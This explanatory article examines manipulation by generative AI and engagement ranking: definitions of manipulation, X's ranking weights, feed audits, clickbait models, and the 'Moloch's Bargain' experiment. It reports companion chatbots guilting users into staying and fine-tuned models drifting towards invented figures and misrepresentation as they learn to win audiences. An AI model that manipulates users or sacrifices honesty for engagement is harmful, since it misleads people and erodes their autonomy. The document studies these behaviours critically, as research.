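# Manipulation by generative AI in the attention economy

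## The basic ideas of attention, persuasion and manipulation

The attention economy is the market in which online platforms compete for people's limited attention and sell it, mostly to advertisers. People use generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or video on request, to write posts and messages that compete for this attention, and companies offer chatbots that compete for it too. A common charge is that AI "industrialises" manipulation, taking it beyond anything human persuaders could manage. Judging that charge requires defining its terms first, because "manipulation" has several rival definitions and "industrialises" can mean at least four things.

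### How attention became something to sell

In a 1971 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He added that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them, and the result usually alarmed them, although they kept their subscriptions.

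Simon drew a design rule from this. A computer or a new department saves the people around it time only if it absorbs more information than it produces, that is, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks".

Advertising gives a platform the opposite incentive. Facebook charges its users nothing, and advertisers pay to show them messages. Each extra minute of scrolling makes room for another advertisement, and each click gives the company more data for choosing the next one. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, lists its "ability to retain or increase users and engagement levels" and its "reliance on advertising revenue" among the factors that could change its results. Its regulatory filings report how many people use its products each day and its average revenue per person, which multiplied together roughly equal the company's revenue.

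No company can observe attention directly, so platforms measure engagement, meaning the clicks, replies, shares and viewing time that content draws. Once revenue rises and falls with these measures, engineers build and test products to raise them. Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, said that the guiding question in the early days was how to "consume as much of your time and conscious attention as possible". The philosopher Michael Klenk takes this remark as a starting point in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024). Simon judged a filter by how much time it saved, but the owner of a social media feed, which filters out far more posts than it shows, judges it by how much time people spend on it.

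Engagement is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for what people value. People often click on things they value, but engagement also rises when content provokes them, worries them or makes it awkward to leave.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether honest or dishonest. Simon's father had a rule for dealing with it, "Never sign in the presence of a salesman", because people tend to notice the flaw in a fluent argument only the next day. The rule protects against honest and dishonest sellers alike. Manipulation is, roughly, the dishonest part of persuasion, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than giving them reasons to weigh. Philosophers disagree about exactly where manipulation begins, and the disagreement matters more for machines than for salesmen.

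Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner, that they are going to bed. The chatbot replies that it will be lonely all night and asks whether they really have to go. The user stays another twenty minutes. Real companion apps send messages like this, according to Harvard's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025). Was the user manipulated?

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a 2024 paper by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, settles such cases by looking at how the message works. An output likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences is rational persuasion if it does so through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (the mental shortcuts people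 use to decide) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. On this definition the chatbot's reply is manipulation, because it plays on guilt and claims loneliness, which according to the paper no AI system can feel. A reminder that the user still had to send a form by midnight would also have kept the user online, but by giving a relevant fact.

This approach separates the process of influence from its outcome. Honest argument can still lead to harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, an AI system persuades someone to eat a healthier diet, which then turns into an eating disorder. They argue that manipulation harms a person's autonomy even when the result is good. They admit that honest argument and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite solid medical evidence and shame a client's body in the same session.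 Emotion alone does not make a message manipulative, because good reasoning takes relevant feelings into account.

The definition is practical because a researcher can apply it to a transcript. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds its measurements on the same framework. The definition's weak point is the word "exploits". People accept what a credible source says without deliberating, and they are often right to. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, uses such cases to argue against any test based on bypassing conscious thought, since it would classify much ordinary, harmless influence as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues can answer that the influence must also degrade the decision, but then somebody has to judge what a good decision would have been.

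Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not conscious of and could not easily discover. Klenk (2021) sets out their view in *(Online) manipulation* before arguing against it. The reasoning behind the view is that people who see an influence can allow for it, as they would for any other fact, and so still make the decision themselves. Most people who write about AI still use some version of this view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's "full awareness or understanding", and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) calls it often covert. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) tests chatbots for manipulation by comparing the stated intent (to help, to inform) with a hidden one (to sell an upgrade, to retain the user).

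Under the concealment view, whether the farewell is manipulative depends on what the user understands. A user who takes the reply as affection, unaware that the company gains from longer sessions, has been manipulated. The view also implies that a user who knows how the app makes money, recognises the guilt trip and stays anyway has not been manipulated. Its defenders accept this and say that such a user simply acted on a bad reason.

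Klenk doubts that manipulation must be hidden, and gives everyday examples in which the target is aware of it. A father tells his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip even though she knows what he is doing. A moderate Republican on Twitter understands that the feed favours posts that provoke her emotions, and still comes away angrier at the left. There is also a moral objection. If manipulation no longer counts as manipulation once it is exposed, then victims are partly responsible for preventing it, and governments will be tempted to educate the public when they should be regulating the companies.

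Susser and colleagues also require intent, and here chatbots cause special trouble, because it may be that nobody wrote the line about being lonely, or even approved it. (Susser is a co-author of the El-Sayed paper as well. That paper quotes the hidden-influence definition and then leaves both concealment and intent out of its own.)

Klenk instead asks why a particular method of influence was used. On this account, influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect on a person and the choice of method is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to that person. In the 2021 version, the manipulator still has aims. Later versions replace aims with functions, so a system can be manipulative even when no one involved meant any harm. Suppose a website owner uses software that tests several page designs and automatically keeps the one that sells most. If that design makes cancelling a subscription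 exhausting, the owner has manipulated customers through indifference. Klenk makes the same argument about YouTube's "watch next" recommendations, which keep people watching whether or not a video gives them any reason to watch it.

So the chatbot's claim to be lonely is manipulative if the system picked it because such lines have lengthened conversations, whether or not the user sees through it. More surprisingly, the true reminder about the midnight form would also be manipulative if the system had picked it only because it keeps people online. Klenk accepts this kind of result and discusses a politician who argues soundly only because sound arguments happen to win votes.

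Reinforcement learning is one way a chatbot could acquire such a habit without anyone designing it. In this kind of training, a system produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each, and is adjusted so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For chatbots, the score often comes from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, so training favours whatever those people approved of, whether or not their reasons were good.

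The indifference view is hard to apply because a transcript alone cannot show whether a message is manipulative. Two identical sentences may have been chosen in different ways. Klenk suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons, but nobody has turned that into a routine test. Klenk also concedes that the view risks classifying all generative AI as manipulative, which would make the label useless. The El-Sayed definition is easier to use for measuring single messages. Klenk's view better describes the attention economy as a whole, where systems select content by its effects and few people involved intend to deceive anyone.

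### Public reasoning

These definitions concern one person at a time, but much of the worry about AI and attention concerns public reasoning, the process by which citizens form beliefs, exchange reasons and judge whom to trust on common questions. The usual ideal, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is that "no force except that of the better argument" should count in a well-run debate. No society has come close to this ideal, and it is too idealized a standard to measure, but we can measure three less ambitious things.

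Accurate beliefs are the simplest to measure. Researchers ask people factual questions with known answers, or show them true and false headlines and count how often they tell the two apart. The exchange of reasons across disagreement takes more work to measure. Researchers have to look at whether people encounter opposing views, whether the replies contain arguments or abuse, and how warmly each side feels towards the other. Well-placed trust means trusting reliable sources more than unreliable ones.

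People can trust information too little as well as too much. A person who disbelieves everything will reject every true headline along with the false ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the spread of manipulative AI content could erode public trust in information systems. This could happen even if the content changed few people's minds about its subject.

### Reading the size of an effect

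Experiments on persuasion mostly report their results in one of two units. The first is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far people's scores typically fall from the average. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and their ratings have an SD of 25 points. A message that raises the average rating by 5 points then has an effect of 0.2 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message rates the policy higher than about 58% of those who did not read it. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

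A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If 40% of one group sign a petition and 45% of another do, the effect is 5 percentage points, even though the signing rate is one-eighth higher in the second group. Researchers often describe shifts on a 0-to-100 attitude scale in percentage points too. An average shift of 5 on such a scale can come from everyone moving a little or from one person in ten moving by 50, so it does not mean that 5 people in 100 changed sides.

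Whichever unit is used, the measured effect depends on the comparison. An AI-written message will look far more persuasive compared with no message than compared with a competent human-written one.

### Four meanings of "industrialised"

Klenk writes that generative AI enables "automated, effective manipulation at scale". That short phrase holds several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. AI is stronger. In a single conversation it changes minds more than a human persuader would. The fair test assigns people at random to an AI system or a skilled human, on the same issue.
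2. AI is better tailored. It fits the message to the person, and the fit adds to the effect. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply. They see little wrong with tailoring as such (someone with a history of burnout should hear the arguments for rest that apply to them), but an anxious person is also an easier target for fearmongering. The test here compares tailored and untailored messages from the same model, since otherwise tailoring gets the credit for good writing.
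3. AI is cheaper. It produces persuasive material at so little cost per message that volume stops being a constraint, and no human could review it all.
4. AI reaches further. It moves people outside experiments, where nobody pays them to read to the end and they can scroll past.

Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. An AI system no more persuasive than a person could still matter a great deal if it costs a thousandth as much to run. The total effect of a campaign is the average effect per person reached times the number of people reached. A canvasser who wins over 5 in every 100 of 200 voters gains 10 votes. A system that wins over only 1 in 1,000 gains 2,000 votes if two million people read its messages. Producing messages cheaply does not guarantee that many readers, because by Simon's argument every extra message competes for the same limited hours of attention.

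## How ranking by engagement selects angry and divisive posts

Users of Twitter, which became X in July 2023, produce about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to the review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Most large platforms choose which posts to show through engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how a system predicts each user will react to them. This favours angry posts when they draw more of the reactions that the company counts, even if nobody at the company likes such posts.

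### How a feed scores a post

Most companies keep the details of their ranking systems secret. X released much of its ranking code in March 2023 and newer versions in 2026, so outsiders know more about its feed than about most others.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe how the 2023 version worked. When someone opened the app, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the person followed and the rest from strangers. A simple model narrowed the pool. A large neural network then estimated, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular person would like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. Finally the system multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, added up the results and sorted the posts by their totals:

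score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of reaction k, which the network learns to predict from past behaviour. The weight wₖ is how much the company decides that reaction is worth.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A given user has a 5% chance of liking a calm post about a new cycle lane and a 1% chance of replying, so the post scores 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.15. The same user has a 2% chance of liking a hostile post that calls the lane's supporters idiots and a 4% chance of replying, so that post scores 1 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.42. The hostile post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. With these probabilities, it ranks higher whenever a reply has more weight than a like.

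The numbers in that example are invented, but X's own weights are similar. Social Media Today, a trade publication, lists the main ones from the August 2026 release:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
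| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply is therefore worth ten likes, as in the example. In 2023 it was worth 27, because X gave replies a weight of 13.5 and likes a weight of 0.5. A reply that the post's author engaged with had a weight of 75.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, explains that these weights apply to the probability that the person looking at the feed will like or report a post, not to the number of likes or reports. After the August release, some people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a huge weight to affect the ranking at all.

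Because some weights are negative, the formula can push hostile posts down as well as up. On the August 2026 weights, the hostile post in the example scores 0.21. If the network also predicted a 0.5% chance that the user would tap "not interested", the post would lose 0.215 and fall below zero. People who tap a button to get rid of a post that annoys them therefore see fewer posts like it, while people who argue with it see more.

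Outsiders cannot confirm that the published code matches what X actually runs, as several readers complained under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued after the 2023 release that data matters much more than code, because it contains the patterns in users' behaviour. The formula has no term for anger, so if the feed favours angry posts, it does so because people react to them. Researchers have to look at actual feeds to find out whether this happens.

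### Why reactions and wishes come apart

A defender of engagement ranking could say that people show what they want by what they do, which economists call revealed preference. Engagement ranking does well by that standard. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on personalised feeds, collects some of the companies' own figures. A group of Twitter users kept on a chronological feed for a long period were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day in November 2021. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram when Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020.

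Users' stated preferences, meaning what they say they want to see, can conflict with what their engagement suggests. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host wants the guest to be happy and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would take them away.

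Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self responds only to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Only when a post does not appeal does the reflective self get to decide. Four numbers settle what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self, for as long as it is still interested.
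- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time one post takes.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

For a user who visits at all, the averages are:

posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the posts the user wanted to read, and the part with p covers the posts they read after they wanted to stop.

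With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, a user reads 10 posts on average and gains 5 units of benefit if no post hooks the impulsive self (p = 0). At p = 0.8 the user reads 14 posts but gains only 1 unit, and at p = 5/6 the user reads 15 posts and gains nothing. Above that point a visit would leave the user worse off, so the user, foreseeing this, stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that if a platform can vary only the moreishness of its content, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

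Better content would lengthen the session too. With p = 0 and q raised to about 0.93, the same user reads 14 posts and gains 7. Both sessions last 14 posts, so the company cannot tell from the length whether the user gained 7 or 1.

The company in this model has no advertisers and wants only to please its users, but it fails because it assumes their behaviour shows what they want. Gripping posts can still be good for users. Where the most gripping posts are also more valuable, engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. The model does not establish whether making real political feeds more gripping helps or harms their users. Treating the wishes people hold on reflection as their real ones is also a judgement, not a finding. For example, someone who says in a survey that they want less celebrity gossip may be describing the person they would like to be.

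### What early studies of clicks and shares found

For years, researchers mostly studied which posts drew reactions, because they could collect that data without a platform's help. In 2017, William Brady and colleagues reported that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet, such as "shame" or "evil", was associated with about 20% more sharing. Later attempts to replicate the result had mixed success. In 2021, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, linked posts about political opponents to higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter. Rathje and colleagues cautioned that their results were correlational and that they could not tell how much the platforms' algorithms contributed.

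Claire Robertson and colleagues found better evidence about cause in tests run by the news site Upworthy, which showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. Their 2023 study found that each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. The effect is small, but because the story was the same and the visitors were assigned at random, it came from the headline. In 2024 Killian McLoughlin and colleagues connected outrage to misinformation. They found that links to unreliable sources provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones, and that people were willing to share stories that provoked outrage without reading them.

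The pattern also appears in video. In *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election*, Solovev, Drolsbach and colleagues (2025) used language models to code 25,292 TikTok videos that German politicians and parties posted in the months before the vote. About half contained out-group animosity, meaning hostility towards the opposing side. After allowing for differences between accounts, those videos had 49% more likes, 57% more shares and 79% more comments than others. They had only 37% more views, so a larger audience does not explain all the extra comments. Videos expressing disgust got nearly twice as many shares, but those expressing fear got slightly fewer likes.

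None of this evidence isolates the effect of ranking. People can only like a post they have seen, so engagement figures already include the algorithm's effect on who saw it. The people who saw an angry post may also have followed its author because they wanted angry posts.

### The 2023 audit of Twitter's feed

The cleaner approach is to compare two feeds for the same person at the same moment. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant, while the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The extension covered the page so that participants didn't see the feed during collection. Participants were then asked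 about all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it attacked the other side, and how it left them feeling about each side.

Tweets picked by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet it picked would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Sadness and anxiety rose by about half as much. Partisanship and out-group animosity each rose by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, expressed anger rose by 0.75 SD.

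Readers also felt angrier (0.27 SD) and thought worse of the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better of their own (0.08 SD). The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test whether their feeds bring users back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more of the other three emotions, including anger.

Readers valued the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. Across tweets of every kind, they valued the algorithm's choices slightly more, by 0.06 SD. The audit therefore does not show that engagement ranking gives people a worse feed overall. The algorithm failed on politics, where it chose tweets that people reacted to but would rather not have seen.

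The strength of this evidence depends on the chronological baseline, which controls for whom each person follows. If someone follows many angry pundits, both of their feeds will be angry, and the comparison will cancel out the anger the feeds share. The baseline cannot show whether the algorithm increased anger by reordering posts from followed accounts or by adding posts from strangers, because the algorithm did both. A chronological feed is also not a neutral sample of what people say, because it favours whoever posts most often. And if years of engagement ranking had already changed what people write, both feeds would contain the change and the comparison would miss it.

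Milli and colleagues note that their volunteers came from a crowd-working site and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The volunteers also rated every tweet, when in normal use they could have scrolled past some. However, the researchers pre-registered their hypotheses and got similar results when they had the language model GPT-4 rate the tweets' content. A separate audit by Paul Bouchaud and colleagues also found that Twitter's ranking picked more emotional tweets than a chronological feed did.

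### Newer audits and the weight on replies

Milli and colleagues showed what the algorithm selected but not which reactions led it to select those posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) answer this question for X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they collected both feeds from 715 American users, who also filled in a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 basic values, such as tradition, tolerance and hedonism. The researchers scored the posts on the same values.

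The accounts people followed mostly matched their values, but the posts the algorithm promoted tended to clash with them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to users engaging more with content they disagree with. The researchers' own account, in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, is narrower. People mostly liked posts they agreed with, but their replies often went to posts they objected to, and the algorithm gave replies far more weight.

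Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). As a rough calculation, assuming all the other interactions were likes and using the weights X published in 2023, the 6.8 replies in every 100 interactions would be worth about 92 points and the 93.2 likes about 47. A user who mostly likes posts could therefore still get a feed shaped more by the posts they argue with.

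The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues found that Democrats objected more than Republicans to the posts they replied to, though Epstein told 404 Media that X might also have more right-wing content. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in a post quoted by 404 Media that the system's reply predictor had been "the largest contributor" to people seeing ragebait, and that X knew angry replies were bringing users more of it. Bier said that in July 2026 X gave the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. The boost in the published code is smaller. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which quadruples it. The size of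 the drop in ragebait is Bier's own estimate, and checking it would require feeds from before and after the change.

Li and Gao compared posts from the 2024 US election that drew the same total engagement, and found that those linking to low-credibility sites got more reposts and fewer replies. Replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on an average low-credibility post, against 46% on a high-credibility one. A heavy weight on replies may therefore promote quarrels while holding back dubious links, which makes the case for X reducing that weight less clear. Li and Gao also simulated the 2023 algorithm with 2,083 sets of weights, and about three-quarters of them widened the exposure advantage of low-credibility posts.

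They blame the adding of engagement counts, since enough likes and reposts can always make up for missing replies in a sum. They may be right about misinformation, but they also class replies as "thoughtful" responses because a reply takes effort to write. Epstein's results give reason to doubt that classification, and people also put effort into quarrels.

There is little comparable evidence from other platforms. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) finds that on Twitter, before it became X, provocateurs and influencers seem to have gained visibility in the engagement feed, while news organisations mostly lost it. On TikTok, comparisons can easily mislead, according to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026). In one analysis of videos about Israel and Gaza, pro-Palestinian videos had nearly five times the average views of pro-Israeli ones but a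 lower median, because a few very popular videos raised the average. The German study covers many more accounts, but it measured reactions to politicians' videos, not what TikTok showed each user.

### Do users choose this content themselves?

People choose whom to follow and what to click, so the algorithm may be getting the blame for their tastes. The strongest evidence for this view comes from YouTube. Journalists and researchers once said that its recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" towards extreme politics. Later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links on other sites. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* states that the data on what individual accounts watched overturn the original claim.

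Epstein and colleagues found that most of the accounts users followed on X did not clash with their values, which suggests that users had not asked for the clashing posts they were getting.

The algorithm partly shapes whom people follow, since they tend to follow accounts that the feed has already shown them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which X users who saw the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. A chronological feed therefore partly reflects earlier ranking, so an audit that uses one as its baseline will tend to understate the algorithm's effect.

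Milli and colleagues also tested more directly the objection that the algorithm only serves people's considered tastes. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they built a third feed from the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, though the two should have been much alike if the objection were right.

But the objection is still partly right. Almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from, since they had only twenty tweets in total, half of them picked by the algorithm. Even so, some of the hostility in a political feed is there because readers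 want it, and they say so when asked.

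## How people and AI models learn to write what the ranking rewards

An audit that compares two feeds doesn't measure how ranking changes what people post. People can see which of their posts do well, and many adjust what they write. If a platform's ranking favours anger, its feed can get angrier even while the formula stays the same, because there are more angry posts to choose from. Companies can now train AI models on the same kind of feedback. A small model can learn in an hour or two from a thousand pairs of messages, labelled with which message in each pair did better with an audience.

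### Why clickbait and quality can rise together

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models posting as a contest. Two or more creators each make one post and decide how much quality and how many tricks to put into it. Readers like quality and dislike tricks, such as a sensational headline or an insult, but both raise engagement, and tricks take less effort. The platform shows each reader the post with the highest engagement, leaving out any that the reader would rather not read at all. A creator gains 1 if the platform shows their post, and their effort is subtracted whether or not it does.

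In the simplest version of the model:

engagement = quality + tricks

reader's benefit = quality − tricks/t + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

Here t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and α is the reader's benefit from a post made with no effort. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the effort a unit of tricks takes relative to a unit of quality. A benefit of zero means the reader would do just as well doing something else.

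Creators still invest in quality, even though tricks produce the same engagement at a lower cost, because readers can leave. Suppose t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1. A post with one unit of tricks and no quality has an engagement of 1 and costs its creator 0.1. The reader's benefit is exactly zero, so any more tricks would make the reader leave. To beat this post, a rival has to add quality so that readers will stay despite more tricks. With 0.5 units of quality and 1.5 of tricks, the rival's post has an engagement of 2 and costs 0.65, and the reader's benefit is still zero.

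Immorlica and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. They study equilibria, in which no creator could do better by changing plans alone. Creators have to randomise to reach one, because a rival could beat any predictable post by doing slightly more. If all readers have the same tolerance for tricks, and tricks take effort, then of any two posts that creators might make in equilibrium, the one with more tricks is at least as high in quality. If tolerances differ, this holds among posts aimed at the same kind of reader. The model thus predicts well-researched articles with lurid headlines.

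How readers fare depends on what the platform ranks by. With two creators, free tricks (γ = 0), t = 1 and α = 1, the post a reader sees has these averages:

| The platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (it picks at random) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by engagement gives readers as much quality as ranking by quality does, but creators' tricks cancel the whole benefit. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when readers are alike and α is positive, readers are better off with random picks than with engagement ranking, even though random picks give creators no reason to make any effort. When readers differ, either method can be better for them.

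They also show that engagement ranking can produce less total engagement than quality ranking would. This can happen when readers differ enough in their tolerance, because each creator then aims at one small group and has little reason to invest in quality. A company that wanted to rank by quality would first have to measure it, perhaps by asking a sample of users.

When tricks take more effort, the average quality of what readers see goes down, because creators put more of their total effort into tricks. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make them easier to game. By the same logic, an AI model that lets creators produce sensational headlines without effort would improve quality too. But the table shows that when tricks take no effort, readers gain nothing from the high quality of what they see.

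The evidence for the model is thin. Immorlica and colleagues tested it on data from Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, measuring tricks by the anger of the tweet's author and quality by the number of likes. Anger and likes were positively but weakly correlated, at most 0.14, and for non-political tweets in the chronological feed there was practically no correlation. Likes are also a poor measure of quality, because they are a form of engagement, which anger is supposed to raise, so angry tweets could get more likes without being any better. The model also assumes that readers know what a post is worth to them before they read it, but much clickbait works because they don't.

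### How likes teach people to express outrage

The creators in this model calculate their best move, but ordinary users are more likely to learn by trial and error. In 2021, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues looked for signs of this in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people (*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*). They trained a program to recognise moral outrage and checked whether people who got more likes and shares for outrage on one day expressed more of it the next. A doubling of this feedback predicted 2–3% more outrage the next day, after allowing for how much each person tweeted and the feedback on their other tweets.

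The link was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, who may have already learned from earlier feedback. It was also weaker among people in politically extreme networks, who expressed more outrage to begin with and perhaps knew without likes that it was welcome. Brady and colleagues argue that even a small daily effect can add up, though they estimated the effect only from one day to the next.

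Tweet histories cannot prove that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 participants each. On a mock version of Twitter, participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outraged tweets earned more likes, participants chose them more and more often, even if the feed they had seen beforehand contained only neutral tweets. The experiments show that people can quickly learn what a network rewards. But the researchers had given participants an incentive to collect likes, so the results don't show how much people care about those rewards in everyday life.

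Ranking affects this learning because it determines how many people see a post, and so how many can like it. A company can therefore teach outrage without intending to promote it.

### Training AI models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained AI models through a similar process and tested whether they became less honest. According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, the title comes from a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander used Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for races to the bottom, in which competitors give up things they all value to keep up with one another.

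The researchers used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, each with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The experiment ran in four steps:

1. The model reads a source and writes two messages about it. The source is an Amazon product description, the biography of a candidate for Congress or a news article, and the message is a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. The instructions ask for a message that wins customers, votes or likes and stays faithful to the source.
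2. Twenty simulated audience members read both messages, say what they think of them and pick one. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, plays all twenty from short character sketches. (Two examples in the paper are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy Quest*.)
3. The researchers fine-tune the model, meaning that they train it further, on the message that most of the audience picked and the reasoning that the model wrote before it. They fine-tune another copy to predict the audience's stated thoughts as well.
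4. Each trained model writes messages about 1,024 new sources and competes with the untrained model before the simulated audience. GPT-4o then checks all the messages for deception and other problems, using a set question, or "probe", for each.

Training lowers a number called the loss. For the copy that learns from both messages and thoughts, it is:

loss = −log P(preferred message | source) − Σ log P(thought i | source, both messages)

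P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, so the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the preferred message and better at predicting each of the twenty reactions. The copy trained on messages alone uses only the first part of the loss. Neither part rewards lying, but neither penalises it, because the audience never sees the source and cannot catch an invented detail.

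The probes are cruder than their names suggest. The "disinformation" probe checks whether a message contains any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source, so it would flag a correct figure the model remembered from elsewhere and miss a false claim without a number. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the source gave it as at least 78. The populism probe checks for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which a candidate may sincerely mean. The sales probe is closer to what most people would call deception, because it checks for unfair or deceptive commercial practices, in wording based on American consumer law. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

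### What the percentages mean

According to the abstract, a 7.5% boost in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. The trained model's post won 57.5% of its pairings with the untrained model's, and the 7.5% is the margin over an even 50%, not an increase in likes. Disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. More than 95% of the trained model's posts still passed the disinformation probe.

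The full results vary more than those in the abstract. In this table, the "won" row gives the share of pairings in which the trained model beat the untrained one, and the other rows give the share of messages that a probe flagged before and after training.

| | Qwen, messages only | Qwen, messages and thoughts | Llama, messages only | Llama, messages and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: won | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
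| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 → 1.4% | 0.9 → 1.3% | 2.3 → 2.4% | 2.3 → 2.6% |
| Elections: won | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Elections: unsupported figures | 5.7 → 7.0% | 5.7 → 7.2% | 5.1 → 6.4% | 5.1 → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist phrases | 26.7 → 30.0% | 26.7 → 29.9% | 23.0 → 24.5% | 23.0 → 25.0% |
| Social media: won | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Social media: unsupported figures | 1.7 → 4.0% | 1.7 → 4.8% | 7.8 → 6.6% | 7.8 → 5.5% |
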